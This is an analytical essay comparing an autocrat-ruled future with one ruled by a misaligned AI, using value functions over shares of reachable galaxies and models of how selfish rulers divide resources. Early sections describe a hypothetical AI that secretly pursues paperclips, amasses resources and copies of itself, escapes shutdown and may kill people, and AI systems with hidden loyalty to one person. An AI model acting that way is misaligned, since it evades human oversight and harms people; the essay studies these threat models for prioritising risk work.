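# Linear and Diminishing Value of Resources in Comparing Futures Ruled by an Autocrat and by a Misaligned AI

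## The two futures and the question of shares

People who study the long-term future sometimes compare two ways almost everyone could lose their say over what happens after advanced AI arrives. In an autocrat-ruled future, one person or a very small group takes lasting control of nearly all resources. In an AI-ruled future, AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended hold that control instead. Most people would dread both, but comparing them is useful because effort is limited and a precaution against one kind of ruler can help the other take control. Someone deciding which risk to work on needs some idea of which loss is larger, and by how much.

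The answer depends mostly on how much of the resources the ruler would use for things that anyone else values, and on how value grows with resources. A thousand well-run galaxies might be a thousand times better than one, or only slightly better.

### Two rulers

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an invented example of how the autocrat's rise could begin. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its AIs start improving one another. The government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a partner company control what the other members read,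 and every major decision goes their way. They could seize power openly but don't need to. The story would end in autocracy if one executive then pushed the rest aside and the AI systems obeyed that person alone when the first ships left for other stars. The executive would spend the galaxies on private pleasures and monuments, and perhaps leave something for everybody else.

The stock example of an AI-ruled future is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A company puts it in charge of factories without knowing this. The AI does good work as long as that serves its goal, and it gathers money, machines and copies of itself. Eventually nobody can switch it off, and it turns galaxies into paperclips. It might kill the humans who are in the way, or it might leave them the Earth, which is tiny compared with galaxies. The paperclips stand for any goal that an AI could pick up in training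 and that no human shares.

Neither story is a forecast. 80,000 Hours lists several things that could keep power spread out, including an AI research boom that peters out early enough for laggards to catch up, and commercial competition that gives many actors access to strong AI.

### What the ruler would hold, and for how long

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship or signal that leaves Earth now can reach only part of it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that the reachable region is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can see, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The usual figure in this debate is 10²² stars, in the middle of that range. About three galaxies slip out of reach each year, or one part in five billion. Waiting a million years before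 setting out would put about 0.02% of the total out of reach.

These figures assume travel at close to the speed of light. Ships travelling at a tenth of that speed would reach a thousandth as many galaxies, or some 20 million. The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if the universe's expansion turned out not to accelerate. These assumptions matter less for comparing two rulers, since both face the same limits and the comparison is between fractions of whatever resources are available.

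AI could let a ruler keep control for longer than past tyrants, who needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers and eventually died. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that a workforce of AIs could remove the need to employ and persuade so many people. AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one person could also build that loyalty into their successors. A human ruler's wishes could therefore outlive the ruler, while an AI ruler would not age at all.

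Space settlement adds a further reason. In *Better Futures* (2025), a set of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill considers explosive industrial growth set off by AI, after which settlement of other star systems could begin within years or decades. He argues that the first wave of self-copying probes could permanently hold almost everything that will ever be available, because a settled star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer. The argument is brief and depends on that uncertain claim about defence, but the expansion of the universe gives it some support. On Ord's figures, in about 150 billion years it will have carried every group of galaxies beyond the reach of every other, so no rival from another group could arrive after that, whatever its weapons.

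Strong defences are a problem for the ruler too. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that where defence is stronger than attack, each star or galaxy can govern itself without much fear of conquest. Neighbours might need millions of years even to learn of a crime, and a ruler on Earth could hardly punish a rebellious colony. A probe that leaves now and settles beyond half the reachable radius can never send a message home, and seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance. Lasting control over all of it would therefore require control over the probes' goals at launch. An AI ruler could send copies of itself, but a human ruler would need AI systems that kept the ruler's goals for billions of years.

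### A scale for futures

To measure how much worse one future is than another, MacAskill and Moorhouse set a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. They define it as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so it is an exceptionally good outcome but not the best imaginable.

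We can define the value of any future between extinction and the best feasible future by comparing it with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the *p* at which the lottery is exactly as good as having that future for certain.

Suppose an autocrat keeps the galaxies and gives every living person a long, free and comfortable life on Earth. One judge might find this as good as a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction, and so value it at 0.1. Another might refuse the lottery until the chance of the best future reached 95%, and so value it at 0.95. The two can agree on every fact about life under the autocrat and still disagree about how much is lost when the autocrat keeps the galaxies.

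Equal steps on the scale count equally, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. The numbers therefore don't match the loose way in which people call one thing "twice as good" as another, and they can be surprising. For example, anyone who puts a pleasant future at 0.5 must rate a lottery with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction as better than that future. They can still think it wrong to run the lottery, because they may object to gambling with other people's lives however good the odds.

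The scale also requires a moral view that can rank any two prospects consistently. Technically, the view must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility. Some reasonable moral views hold that certain outcomes can't be compared, and the scale can't represent those views. Futures worse than extinction fall below 0.

### The valued share

The other quantity is the valued share, the fraction of reachable resources that goes to ends people other than the ruler would value. With 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars in reach, even a tiny fraction includes a very large number of stars.

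| Valued share | Galaxies | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 10 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 in 100 | 200 million | 10²⁰ |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in 20 billion | 1 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 10²² | less than one | 1 |

The valued share depends on how resources are used, regardless of who owns them. If an autocrat keeps a galaxy and fills it with free and happy people, the galaxy counts toward the share because others value that use. A galaxy that the autocrat gives to people who waste it adds nothing. The measure is also crude, because it sorts resources only into well used and badly used. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that the very best uses produce far more value per unit than good ones. If so, two futures with the same valued share could still differ enormously in value.

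On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources well used, so the billionth good galaxy adds as much as the first. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. On a saturating view, each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, and total value approaches a limit, so the first good star system might matter immensely and the ten-billionth hardly at all.

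The same shares can give different comparisons, depending on how value grows with resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the autocrat leaves 1 part in 100 for ends that others value, and the AI leaves 1 part in a million. On a linear view, the autocrat's future contains ten thousand times as much value. On a saturating view where a single galaxy provides nearly all the possible value, both futures are close to the maximum and differ little. If it takes a few million galaxies to provide nearly all the possible value, the autocrat's future is almost as good as any could be and the AI's is nearly worthless.

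The comparison also depends on who counts as "others", and the same ruler can do well under one definition and badly under another. If "others" means the people alive now, a small fraction of one solar system's resources could keep them all in luxury, and the comparison depends mostly on whether the ruler would kill or mistreat them. If it means all humans, including those not yet born, the galaxies matter as room for more lives. If it means all minds, some of what an AI spends on itself may belong in the valued share, because AIs might have lives that are good for them and that an impartial judge should count.

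### How the question arose

The ideas in this section developed over about eighteen months, starting with a dispute about the word "alignment". On 10 March 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett posted *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Barnett (2024) distinguishes an AI that does what a person wants because it shares that person's values from one that does so only because the two have struck a bargain. Barnett thought that bargains might be enough to give humans a good future, even if the universe filled up with beings whose preferences they didn't share. AIs could own property, sell their labour and obey the law, while humans lived comfortably on their capital.

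The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that this could still be a disaster if returns to resources are linear. Aligned AIs would bring humanity 100% of the value, while misaligned AIs that kept humans alive and happy but cared directly about nothing humans value might bring a millionth. Greenblatt did not derive the millionth, which illustrates how small the share could be. In the same reply, Greenblatt distinguished two harms that people tend to conflate. A takeover might be violent and terrible for those alive, and it might put the universe's resources to poor use, but either could happen without the other.

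Barnett answered that human consumption had no special claim over AI consumption from an impartial standpoint, and that linear returns didn't deserve very much weight anyway. To support the second point, Barnett compared a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe with a 10% chance of controlling 90% of it, where losing either bet means controlling nothing. On a linear view the second bet is about nine times better (0.09 against 0.0099), but Barnett would usually take the first. Because preferences between gambles define the scale of value, an impartial judge with that preference would, by definition, place diminishing value on resources. But Barnett stated the preference "from a personal perspective", and a wish for one's own safety would produce the same choice.

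That exchange was about AIs. Davidson (2025) introduced the human ruler in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of rough notes posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 10 January 2025. Davidson compared a person who would actually seize power with an AI that would, and leaned, with much hesitation, towards thinking the AI less bad. One reader found it embarrassing how little thought the site had given to whether a typical future under human control would be good. Another disagreed, because the subject had come up often at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and several people had already concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. An edited version, Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, kept the original's leaning. Both versions concentrate on what the rulers would be like and include very little on how value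 grows with the resources they control.

The "Better Futures" essays of August 2025 supplied that part. They contain the 0-to-1 scale, a systematic treatment of linear and bounded views, and a discussion of how the future would go if hardly anyone aims at what is good.

If a selfish person or a misaligned AI ended up with everything that civilisation can reach, what share would each leave for ends that others value, and how much would the difference between those shares be worth?

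## How a share of resources turns into an amount of value

It is easier to start with what a share of the universe is worth, because a judge can work that out without knowing which ruler left it. Let *s* be the valued share and *V* the value of the resulting future, on a scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Then *V* = 0 when *s* = 0, provided the future contains nothing worse than waste, and *V* = 1 when *s* = 1, provided the resources go to the best uses. Judges who agree on both points can still disagree about the value of any share between 0 and 1.

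### Three value functions

A value function turns each share into a score. These three cover most of the disagreement:

- Linear: *V* = *s*
- Saturating: *V* = *s*(1 + *k*) / (*s* + *k*)
- Logarithmic: *V* = ln(1 + *s*/*k*) / ln(1 + 1/*k*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *k* is the half-saturation share. All three functions give 0 when *s* = 0 and 1 when *s* = 1.

The saturating function has a ceiling of 1 + *k* and reaches exactly half of it at *s* = *k*. The factor (1 + *k*) only serves to make *V* equal 1 when *s* = 1, and for small *k* it makes no visible difference. The curve rises quickly at first and then slowly, reaching 90% of the ceiling at nine times *k* and 99% at ninety-nine times *k*. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of what makes one population better than another, uses a curve of the same shape. Its simplified example is the function *x*/(*x*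 + 1), which is 0.5 at *x* = 1 and 0.75 at *x* = 3. Setting *x* = *s*/*k* turns this into the saturating function above, apart from the factor (1 + *k*). The two uses share only the shape. Forethought chose the curve because it gives clean numbers, and applies it separately to each type of experience, so that a world does best by containing many different good ones.

With the logarithmic function, value grows more slowly as resources increase but never reaches a limit. The slowing starts roughly at *k*. Far below *k*, value grows almost in proportion to resources, and far above it, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside views of this kind because they think these views combine the faults of linear and bounded ones. The function is still a useful middle case, because many people feel that a second galaxy matters less than the first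 but aren't sure that value has a limit.

### A judge who cares mostly about one galaxy

The saturating and logarithmic functions need a value for *k*. One candidate is a single galaxy, which is one part in 20 billion of what is in reach, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes "easygoers", who might want the Milky Way filled with flourishing humans and not care much about the rest of the universe. One galaxy would give them a large part of what they want. The table gives scores for five round-number shares, which are not estimates of what either ruler would leave.

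| Valued share | Galaxies | Linear | Saturating | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 2 billion | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 | 0.000001 | 0.99995 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 0.000000001 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is easier to follow in galaxies than in shares. If *k* is one galaxy, the saturating score for *n* galaxies is almost exactly *n*/(*n* + 1). Twenty galaxies score 20/21, or 0.95, and 20,000 galaxies score 20,000/20,001, or 0.99995. The logarithmic score is ln(1 + *n*)/23.7, where 23.7 is ln(20 billion), so twenty galaxies score 3.04/23.7, or 0.13.

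If the share the ruler leaves falls from half of the universe to a tenth, the linear judge counts four-fifths of the value as lost. The saturating judge counts less than a billionth as lost, and the logarithmic judge's value falls by 0.07. The three judges disagree most when the share is one part in a million, meaning the ruler has kept almost everything and left 20,000 galaxies. The linear judge considers this future almost as bad as extinction, the saturating judge considers it almost as good as the best possible future, and the logarithmic judge puts it a little below the middle. All three agree again if the ruler leaves nothing.

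On a linear view, the ratio of two futures' values equals the ratio of their shares of resources. If an autocrat leaves a tenth and an AI leaves a millionth, the autocrat's future is worth 100,000 times as much, whether 20 billion galaxies are within reach or 20 million.

On the saturating view, the first twenty galaxies raise the score from 0 to 0.95, and the remaining 20 billion add only 0.05. Someone who holds this view therefore cares mainly about whether a ruler would leave anything at all, and very little about how generous the ruler would be.

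### Ratios and differences

"A thousand times better" sounds like a reason to do something, but it can describe a trivial gap. A share of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times a share of 10⁻⁹, and on the linear function the values stand in the same proportion. Yet the two futures lie less than a millionth of the scale apart, and both are worth almost nothing. On the saturating function the better future is worth only 1.05 times as much as the worse one, but the gap between them is 0.048, nearly 50,000 times as wide as the linear gap. (This measures each judge's gap on that judge's own scale from 0 to 1. Whether a unit on one judge's scale is worth the same as a unit on another's is a separate and difficult problem.)

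Which number matters depends on the decision. Suppose someone with a linear view can cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and the best feasible future will follow if there is no takeover. An autocrat's rule would have 10⁻⁶ of that future's value, and an AI's would have 10⁻⁹. Preventing the AI's takeover is then worth 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁹) and preventing the autocrat's is worth 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻⁶). These differ by about one part in a million, so the thousandfold ratio gives this person no practical reason to work on one problem before the other. Turning an AI takeover into an autocrat's takeover, with the same one-point change in probability, would be worth about a millionth as much as preventing either.

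The ratio does matter when the alternative is extinction. A linear judge finds a certain future with a share of 10⁻⁹ exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a share of 10⁻⁶ and extinction otherwise. The saturating judge would take the lottery only if the chance of winning were at least 95%. In general, the ratio of the smaller value to the larger is the chance of winning at which the lottery is as good as the certain future.

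Ratios also depend on where the scale starts. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change which preferences between gambles a value function represents, so putting extinction at 0 is a convention. If the worst feasible future were at 0 instead and extinction came out at 0.5, linear values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ would become 0.5000005 and 0.5000000005, and the thousandfold ratio would vanish. The relative sizes of the gaps would not change. On either scale, the gap between a share of a tenth and a share of a millionth is about 100,000 times as wide as the gap between a millionth and a billionth.

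### Two bets

Barnett's two bets are a good test of this. The safe bet is a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe, and the bold bet is a 10% chance of controlling 90%. If the judge would make good use of whatever they controlled, the share they control is the same as the valued share, and the value of a bet is the chance of winning multiplied by the score for the share won.

| Value function | Safe bet | Bold bet |
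|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, *k* = one galaxy | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Saturating, *k* = one galaxy | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The linear judge takes the bold bet. The saturating judge prefers the safe bet by a factor of ten, because 1% of the universe is 200 million galaxies, which this judge already values at practically the maximum. Only the chance of winning then matters, and it is 99% for the safe bet and 10% for the bold one. The logarithmic judge also prefers the safe bet, because the large prize is worth more than the small one (0.996 against 0.81) but not by enough to make up for the lower odds. To match the safe bet, the bold bet would need a 1.1% chance of success for the linear judge, 80% for the logarithmic judge and 99% for the saturating judge.

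The same thing happens with rulers, since nobody knows what a ruler would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocrat would certainly leave one part in a million of resources, and that an AI is equally likely to leave a tenth or nothing. The linear judge compares the average shares, 0.000001 for the autocrat and 0.05 for the AI, and thinks the AI's future is 50,000 times better in expectation. The saturating judge scores the autocrat at 0.99995 and the AI at 0.5. The logarithmic judge rates them nearly equal, at 0.42 for the autocrat and 0.45 for the AI. So a linear judge needs only an estimate of the average share, while a saturating judge needs to know how likely a ruler is to leave nothing.

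A saturating judge will refuse some gambles however large the prize. *The Saturation View* gives a rule for gambles in which losing leaves nothing. Such a gamble is worse than the certain outcome if the chance of winning is lower than the value of the certain outcome divided by the value of the ceiling. One galaxy for certain scores 0.5, so the saturating judge would keep it rather than take a 49% chance of the entire reachable universe. The linear judge would give up the galaxy for a one-in-10-billion chance of the whole reachable universe, and would value that chance at twice as much as the galaxy. The logarithmic judge would want a chance of about 3%.

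Forethought also works through a chain of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. Starting from one galaxy, the reachable universe has room for ten such trades. The linear judge accepts all of them, and so does the logarithmic judge, for whom each tenfold increase adds about 0.1. The saturating judge accepts three, which gives a 99.7% chance of a thousand galaxies and an expected score of 0.9960, and refuses the fourth because it would lower the expected score to 0.9959.

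### Changing the half-saturation share

A saturating judge could set *k* at something other than one galaxy, and the results depend heavily on the choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much more easily satisfied view, on which a "common-sense utopia", a happy and free society confined to our solar system, is at least halfway to the ceiling. With 10²² stars in reach, that puts *k* at about 10⁻²² or lower. A judge who thinks that good things keep adding up long after the first galaxy might instead set *k* at a thousandth of the reachable universe, or 20 million galaxies.

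| Valued share | *k* = one star system | *k* = one galaxy | *k* = a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.991 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 0.99995 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an autocrat leaves a tenth of resources and an AI leaves a millionth, and value runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. If *k* is a star system, the two futures are almost equally good. If *k* is a galaxy, they differ by 0.00005, and if *k* is a thousandth of the universe, they differ by 0.99. On the linear function they differ by 0.1. People who all accept diminishing returns can therefore disagree about whether it matters which ruler wins, and those who set *k* at a thousandth of the universe would care more than someone who uses the linear function.

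The gap in value between the two futures is widest when *k* lies between the two shares. For small *k*, it peaks very nearly at the square root of the shares' product, which for shares of 0.1 and 10⁻⁶ is about 0.0003, or 6 million galaxies. At that *k*, the autocrat's future has close to the maximum value and the AI's has almost none. If *k* is far below both shares, both futures are near the maximum and hardly differ.

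If *k* is far above both shares, the saturating function behaves like a steeper linear one. In the right-hand column, shares of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ score 0.001 and 0.000001, about 1,000 times the share in each case, so the ratio between the scores is again a thousand. As *k* rises beyond 1, even the whole reachable universe wouldn't take a judge halfway to the ceiling, and the entire curve approaches a straight line. With *k* = 100, half of the resources score 0.502. A view can therefore have a ceiling and still be nearly linear in practice, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that many such views are.

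The logarithmic scores also change with *k*, though less abruptly. A share of one part in a million scores 0.73 if *k* is a star system, 0.42 if it is a galaxy and 0.00014 if it is a thousandth of the universe.

The choice between Barnett's two bets is much less sensitive to *k*. With *k* at a thousandth of the reachable universe, the saturating function still favors the safe bet, which scores 0.90 against 0.10 for the bold bet. The two bets become equally good, at 0.099 each, only when *k* reaches a tenth of the reachable universe, or 2 billion galaxies. Someone who uses the saturating function and prefers the safe bet on impartial grounds is therefore committed only to a *k* below that level. With the logarithmic function, the bets are equally good when *k* is about 2% of the reachable universe.

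*Stratified Utopia* gives figures that pin *k* down further. The essay proposes dividing the cosmos between people's everyday values, such as raising children and going to parties, and more sweeping ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. In its illustration, 99% of the cosmos is 99% as good as all of it for the sweeping values, which matches the linear function. For the everyday values, 1% is already 99% as good as the whole. Putting *s* = 0.01 and *V* = 0.99 into the saturating function gives *k* ≈ 0.0001, or about 2 million galaxies. This would mean that a weekend party needs 2 million galaxies to be half as good as it could be, which is surely not what the author meant. Taken literally, the 1% figure is much too cautious for values that one planet could satisfy, and it shows how easily a round number can imply a *k* that nobody intended. The logarithmic function can't fit the figures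 for everyday values with a sensible *k*, because it would need *k* = 10⁻²⁰⁰, far less than a single atom's share of the reachable universe.

Another difficulty is that people with limited wants care about an amount, not a percentage. *Stratified Utopia* reports that the part of its author that enjoys parties wouldn't be pleased to learn that the universe was ten times larger, or sad to learn that it was a tenth of the size. If a judge wants one good galaxy, then *k* as a share depends on how many galaxies there are. The essay cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand rapidly through space, in which humanity might get only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies before reaching another civilisation's territory. With 100,000 galaxies in reach, one galaxy is a share of 10⁻⁵. A ruler who left one part in a million would leave a tenth of a galaxy, and the saturating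 score for that share would fall from 0.99995 to 0.09.

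## How much a selfish human ruler would leave for others

Even a selfish autocrat probably cares a little about other people. Such a ruler could use nearly all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies to benefit others, a fixed share of them, or none. The amount depends on how quickly the ruler's selfish desires weaken as the ruler satisfies them, and on whether the concern for others weakens faster or slower.

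### Three ways to divide a universe

Let *R* be the resources the ruler controls, measured in galaxies. The ruler spends *x* on selfish ends and *y* on other people, so *x* + *y* = *R*, and chooses the split that gives the most satisfaction, *U*. (*U* describes what the ruler wants. It is separate from *V*, the value that a judge puts on the result.) If a little more selfish spending would add more satisfaction than the same amount spent on others, the ruler does better by shifting resources toward selfish ends, and vice versa. The ruler stops shifting when a little more of either would add the same satisfaction, or when all the resources go to one kind of spending.

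A sated ruler gets less and less satisfaction from additional selfish spending but never tires of helping others. This ruler's utility is *U* = *a* ln(*x*) + *my*, where *x* is selfish spending, *y* is spending on others, *a* measures the strength of the selfish wants and *m* measures the concern for others. Selfish spending adds satisfaction at the rate *a*/*x*, while spending on others always adds it at the rate *m*. The ruler therefore spends selfishly until *a*/*x* falls to *m*, which happens at *x* = *a*/*m*, and gives away the rest. If the ruler controls total resources *R*, the share left for others is 1 − (*a*/*m*)/*R*. A ruler who controls *a*/*m* or less leaves nothing.

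Suppose the stopping point *a*/*m* is one galaxy.

| Galaxies controlled | Selfish spending, in galaxies | Share left for others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 billion | 1 | 99.999999995% |

This person is extremely selfish by ordinary standards. An average galaxy holds about 500 billion stars, so when the ruler controls a single star system, *a*/*x* is 500 billion times as large as *m*. At that stage, they would choose a tiny bit more for themselves over 499 billion times as much for everyone else. Yet if they controlled the whole reachable universe, they would give away all but one galaxy. Making them a thousand times more selfish would raise the stopping point to 1,000 galaxies and still leave others 99.999995%. For others to get only half, the stopping point would have to be 10 billion galaxies.

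The result changes if the value the ruler places on spending for others also diminishes. A fixed-share ruler has *U* = *α* ln(*x*) + (1 − *α*) ln(*y*), where *x* is selfish spending, *y* is spending on others, and *α* lies between 0 and 1. A little more selfish spending adds *α*/*x* per unit, and a little more for others adds (1 − *α*)/*y*. Setting these equal, with *x* + *y* = *R*, gives *x* = *αR* and *y* = (1 − *α*)*R*. If *α* is 0.9, the ruler keeps nine-tenths of whatever they control, whether that's a village or 20 billion galaxies. With the same shares, ten times the resources cut both rates to a tenth, so the best split stays the same. Someone who wants to be generous, and feels that giving a tenth of what they own is enough, would behave like this.

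An all-or-nothing ruler has *U* = *x* + *my*, with *m* below 1. Neither desire ever fades. Each galaxy moved from others to the ruler costs *m* and brings 1, a gain of 1 − *m*, so the ruler moves every one of them. It makes no difference whether *m* is 0.001 or 0.999. Someone who cares about strangers almost as much as about themselves leaves exactly as much as someone who cares about nobody. (With *m* above 1, the ruler would give everything away.)

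Here is how the three rulers score if every galaxy they leave goes to the best uses. The saturating scores are calculated with a half-saturation share of one galaxy.

| Ruler | Galaxies left for others | Linear value | Saturating value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, stopping at one galaxy | nearly 20 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-share, *α* = 0.9 | 2 billion | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

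Many people would fall somewhere between these. Suppose a ruler's concern for others fades more slowly than their selfish wants, so that the marginal value of galaxies is 1/*x* when the ruler keeps *x* of them and 1/√*y* when others get *y*. The best split is then *x* = √*y*. With 20 billion galaxies, the ruler keeps about 141,000 and gives away the other 99.999%. So the sated ruler's generosity doesn't require a constant concern for others. If we swap the two curves, others get the 141,000 galaxies, about seven parts in a million. A linear judge would consider that future nearly worthless, while the saturating judge would consider it nearly perfect.

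With enough resources, a ruler's split between the two desires depends much less on how strong each desire is than on how quickly it weakens as more resources go to it. The ruler spends almost everything on the desire that weakens more slowly.

### Which desire fades last

The hopeful view is that people resemble the sated ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another of the "Better Futures" essays. Most people want things for themselves and also want some good for others. A fifth house is worth much less to its owner than the first, but the fifth child saved from malaria matters about as much as the first. While people are short of money, they mostly look after themselves. Once AI has automated the economy, the people making the big decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than today's decision-makers, and more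 luxury would do almost nothing for them. Even those with only a weak wish to do good would then spend nearly all their money on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if people deliberately decide what to do with the cosmos, most of it will go to the desires that weaken most slowly as they are satisfied, but they doubt that those desires will be altruistic.

A selfish person can coherently want more just as strongly however much they already have. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or want more and more shrines to themselves while knowing that the shrines do nobody any good. Some might want galaxy-sized art installations to outdo a rival whose installations are slightly smaller.

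We can add such a want to the sated ruler's function. Let *z* be spending on monuments and let each galaxy of monuments add a constant amount *c*, so that *U* = *a* ln(*x*) + *cz* + *my*. If *c* is larger than *m*, the sated ruler behaves like an all-or-nothing one, spending *a*/*c* on comforts and the rest on monuments and leaving nothing for other people. This happens even if *c* is only slightly larger than *m*. With *a* = 1, *m* = 1 and *c* = 1.01, the ruler spends 0.99 of a galaxy on comforts and turns the other 19,999,999,999 into monuments.

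Only some selfish wants would use up vast resources. Rivalry should matter little to an autocrat who rules alone, with nobody left to outdo, though it could matter more in a small ruling group. Status may also take few resources on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt expects people who compete for it to bid for things like the finest land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which use up few resources however high the price goes. The wants that could use 20 billion galaxies are for copies of oneself, monuments, sheer ownership and perhaps a longer life. Few people seem to have these wants now, but nobody can yet buy such things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced technology to give the rich many more ways to spend on themselves.

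A commenter on Davidson's LessWrong notes makes a more down-to-earth case that human wants are insatiable. The commenter thinks it's close to a myth that people eventually meet their basic needs and turn to helping others, because the standard for basic needs keeps rising. Two hundred years ago, people would have laughed at the idea that air conditioning was a necessity in a hot country. The commenter also points to a common model in which satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so people gain less and less from extra money but never stop wanting it.

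That model doesn't settle how much a ruler would leave for others. The sated ruler's selfish wants follow exactly this logarithm, so they never stop growing, yet the ruler still gives away all but one galaxy because the ruler values the alternative use more. Under a logarithm, the division of the galaxies depends on how the ruler's concern for others scales with resources, and a rising standard of comfort tells us little about that. The commenter's observation is more worrying if the standard of comfort rises with wealth, so that *a* grows with *R*. A sated ruler whose *a* is always proportional to *R* divides resources just as a fixed-share ruler does.

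### Ideals that nobody else shares

Giving up selfish spending isn't enough. A ruler might lose interest in luxury and spend the galaxies on an ideal that everyone else finds worthless, such as a universe full of temples to the ruler's own god. Ideological wants may fade even more slowly than selfish ones. So two fractions matter:

valued share = (share of resources the ruler doesn't spend selfishly) × (part of that share the ruler spends on ends that others value)

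The fixed-share ruler who keeps nine-tenths of the resources and wastes half of the rest leaves a valued share of 5%, while the sated ruler who keeps one galaxy and devotes the other 19,999,999,999 to temples leaves 0%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less optimistic about the second fraction than some people, who think it will be close to 1 because an all-powerful ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what is really valuable, come to care about it and bring it about. They report that a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this even of a global dictator. But people choose advisers who already agree with them. A politician hires experts to carry out a programme and doesn't ask them whether it rests on the wrong values. Many people would also refuse to follow what their wiser selves recommended. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner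 might suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would spend the money elsewhere, and buy the present anyway.

That seems right to me about most people, and rulers have less reason than most to submit to correction. But the second fraction also depends on who is judging. If others only want there to be many free and comfortable lives, a ruler with fairly conventional ideals could satisfy them without any moral insight. Almost any ruler, even a kind one, would score near zero with a judge who thinks only a very particular use of resources has much value.

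The formula also treats everything the ruler spends selfishly as lost, which is a little too harsh. Another commenter under Davidson's notes argues that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want is something from other people, such as love or having everyone cower. A ruler like that would need other people around, and some of them might live well. Someone else replied that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, so the ruler might replace everyone with them.

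Either way, such by-products probably won't add much value. Greenblatt expects the vast majority of value to come from people deliberately trying to create it, with only a small amount arising by accident from ordinary economic activity. For the fixed-share ruler, a by-product worth 1% of selfish spending would add 180 million galaxies to the 2 billion given on purpose. For the all-or-nothing ruler, 1% would be 200 million galaxies, which would be the entire valued share. A saturating judge who is nearly satisfied by a few dozen good galaxies would care a great deal about that 1%.

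Some by-products are bad. A ruler might create servants whose lives are miserable, and a cruel ruler could do worse than leave nothing for others. The scores here count only the good.

### What rich people do now

Billionaires are the closest real example of people with more money than they could need. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, using the 2025 *Forbes* list. If that wealth earns 5% a year after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that amount.

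Both parts of that fraction are rough. Forethought supports the $50 billion with two estimates. The first starts from the 50 biggest American donors, who gave around $16 billion in 2024. About a third of all billionaires live in the United States, so tripling the figure gives $48 billion, although the top 50 includes some people who aren't billionaires and leaves out many who are. The second starts from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million in assets gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they gave at the same rate as the rest, they gave $40–50 billion. The 5% return is an assumption. At 3% the share given would be about 10%, and at 8% it would be about 4%.

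A bigger problem is how to count savings. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Forethought guesses that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. If so, they spend $100–250 billion a year, including $50–200 billion on themselves, and reinvest the remaining $550–700 billion of their income. We could therefore call billionaires 94% selfish if we count savings as selfish, or as little as 50% selfish if we leave them out.

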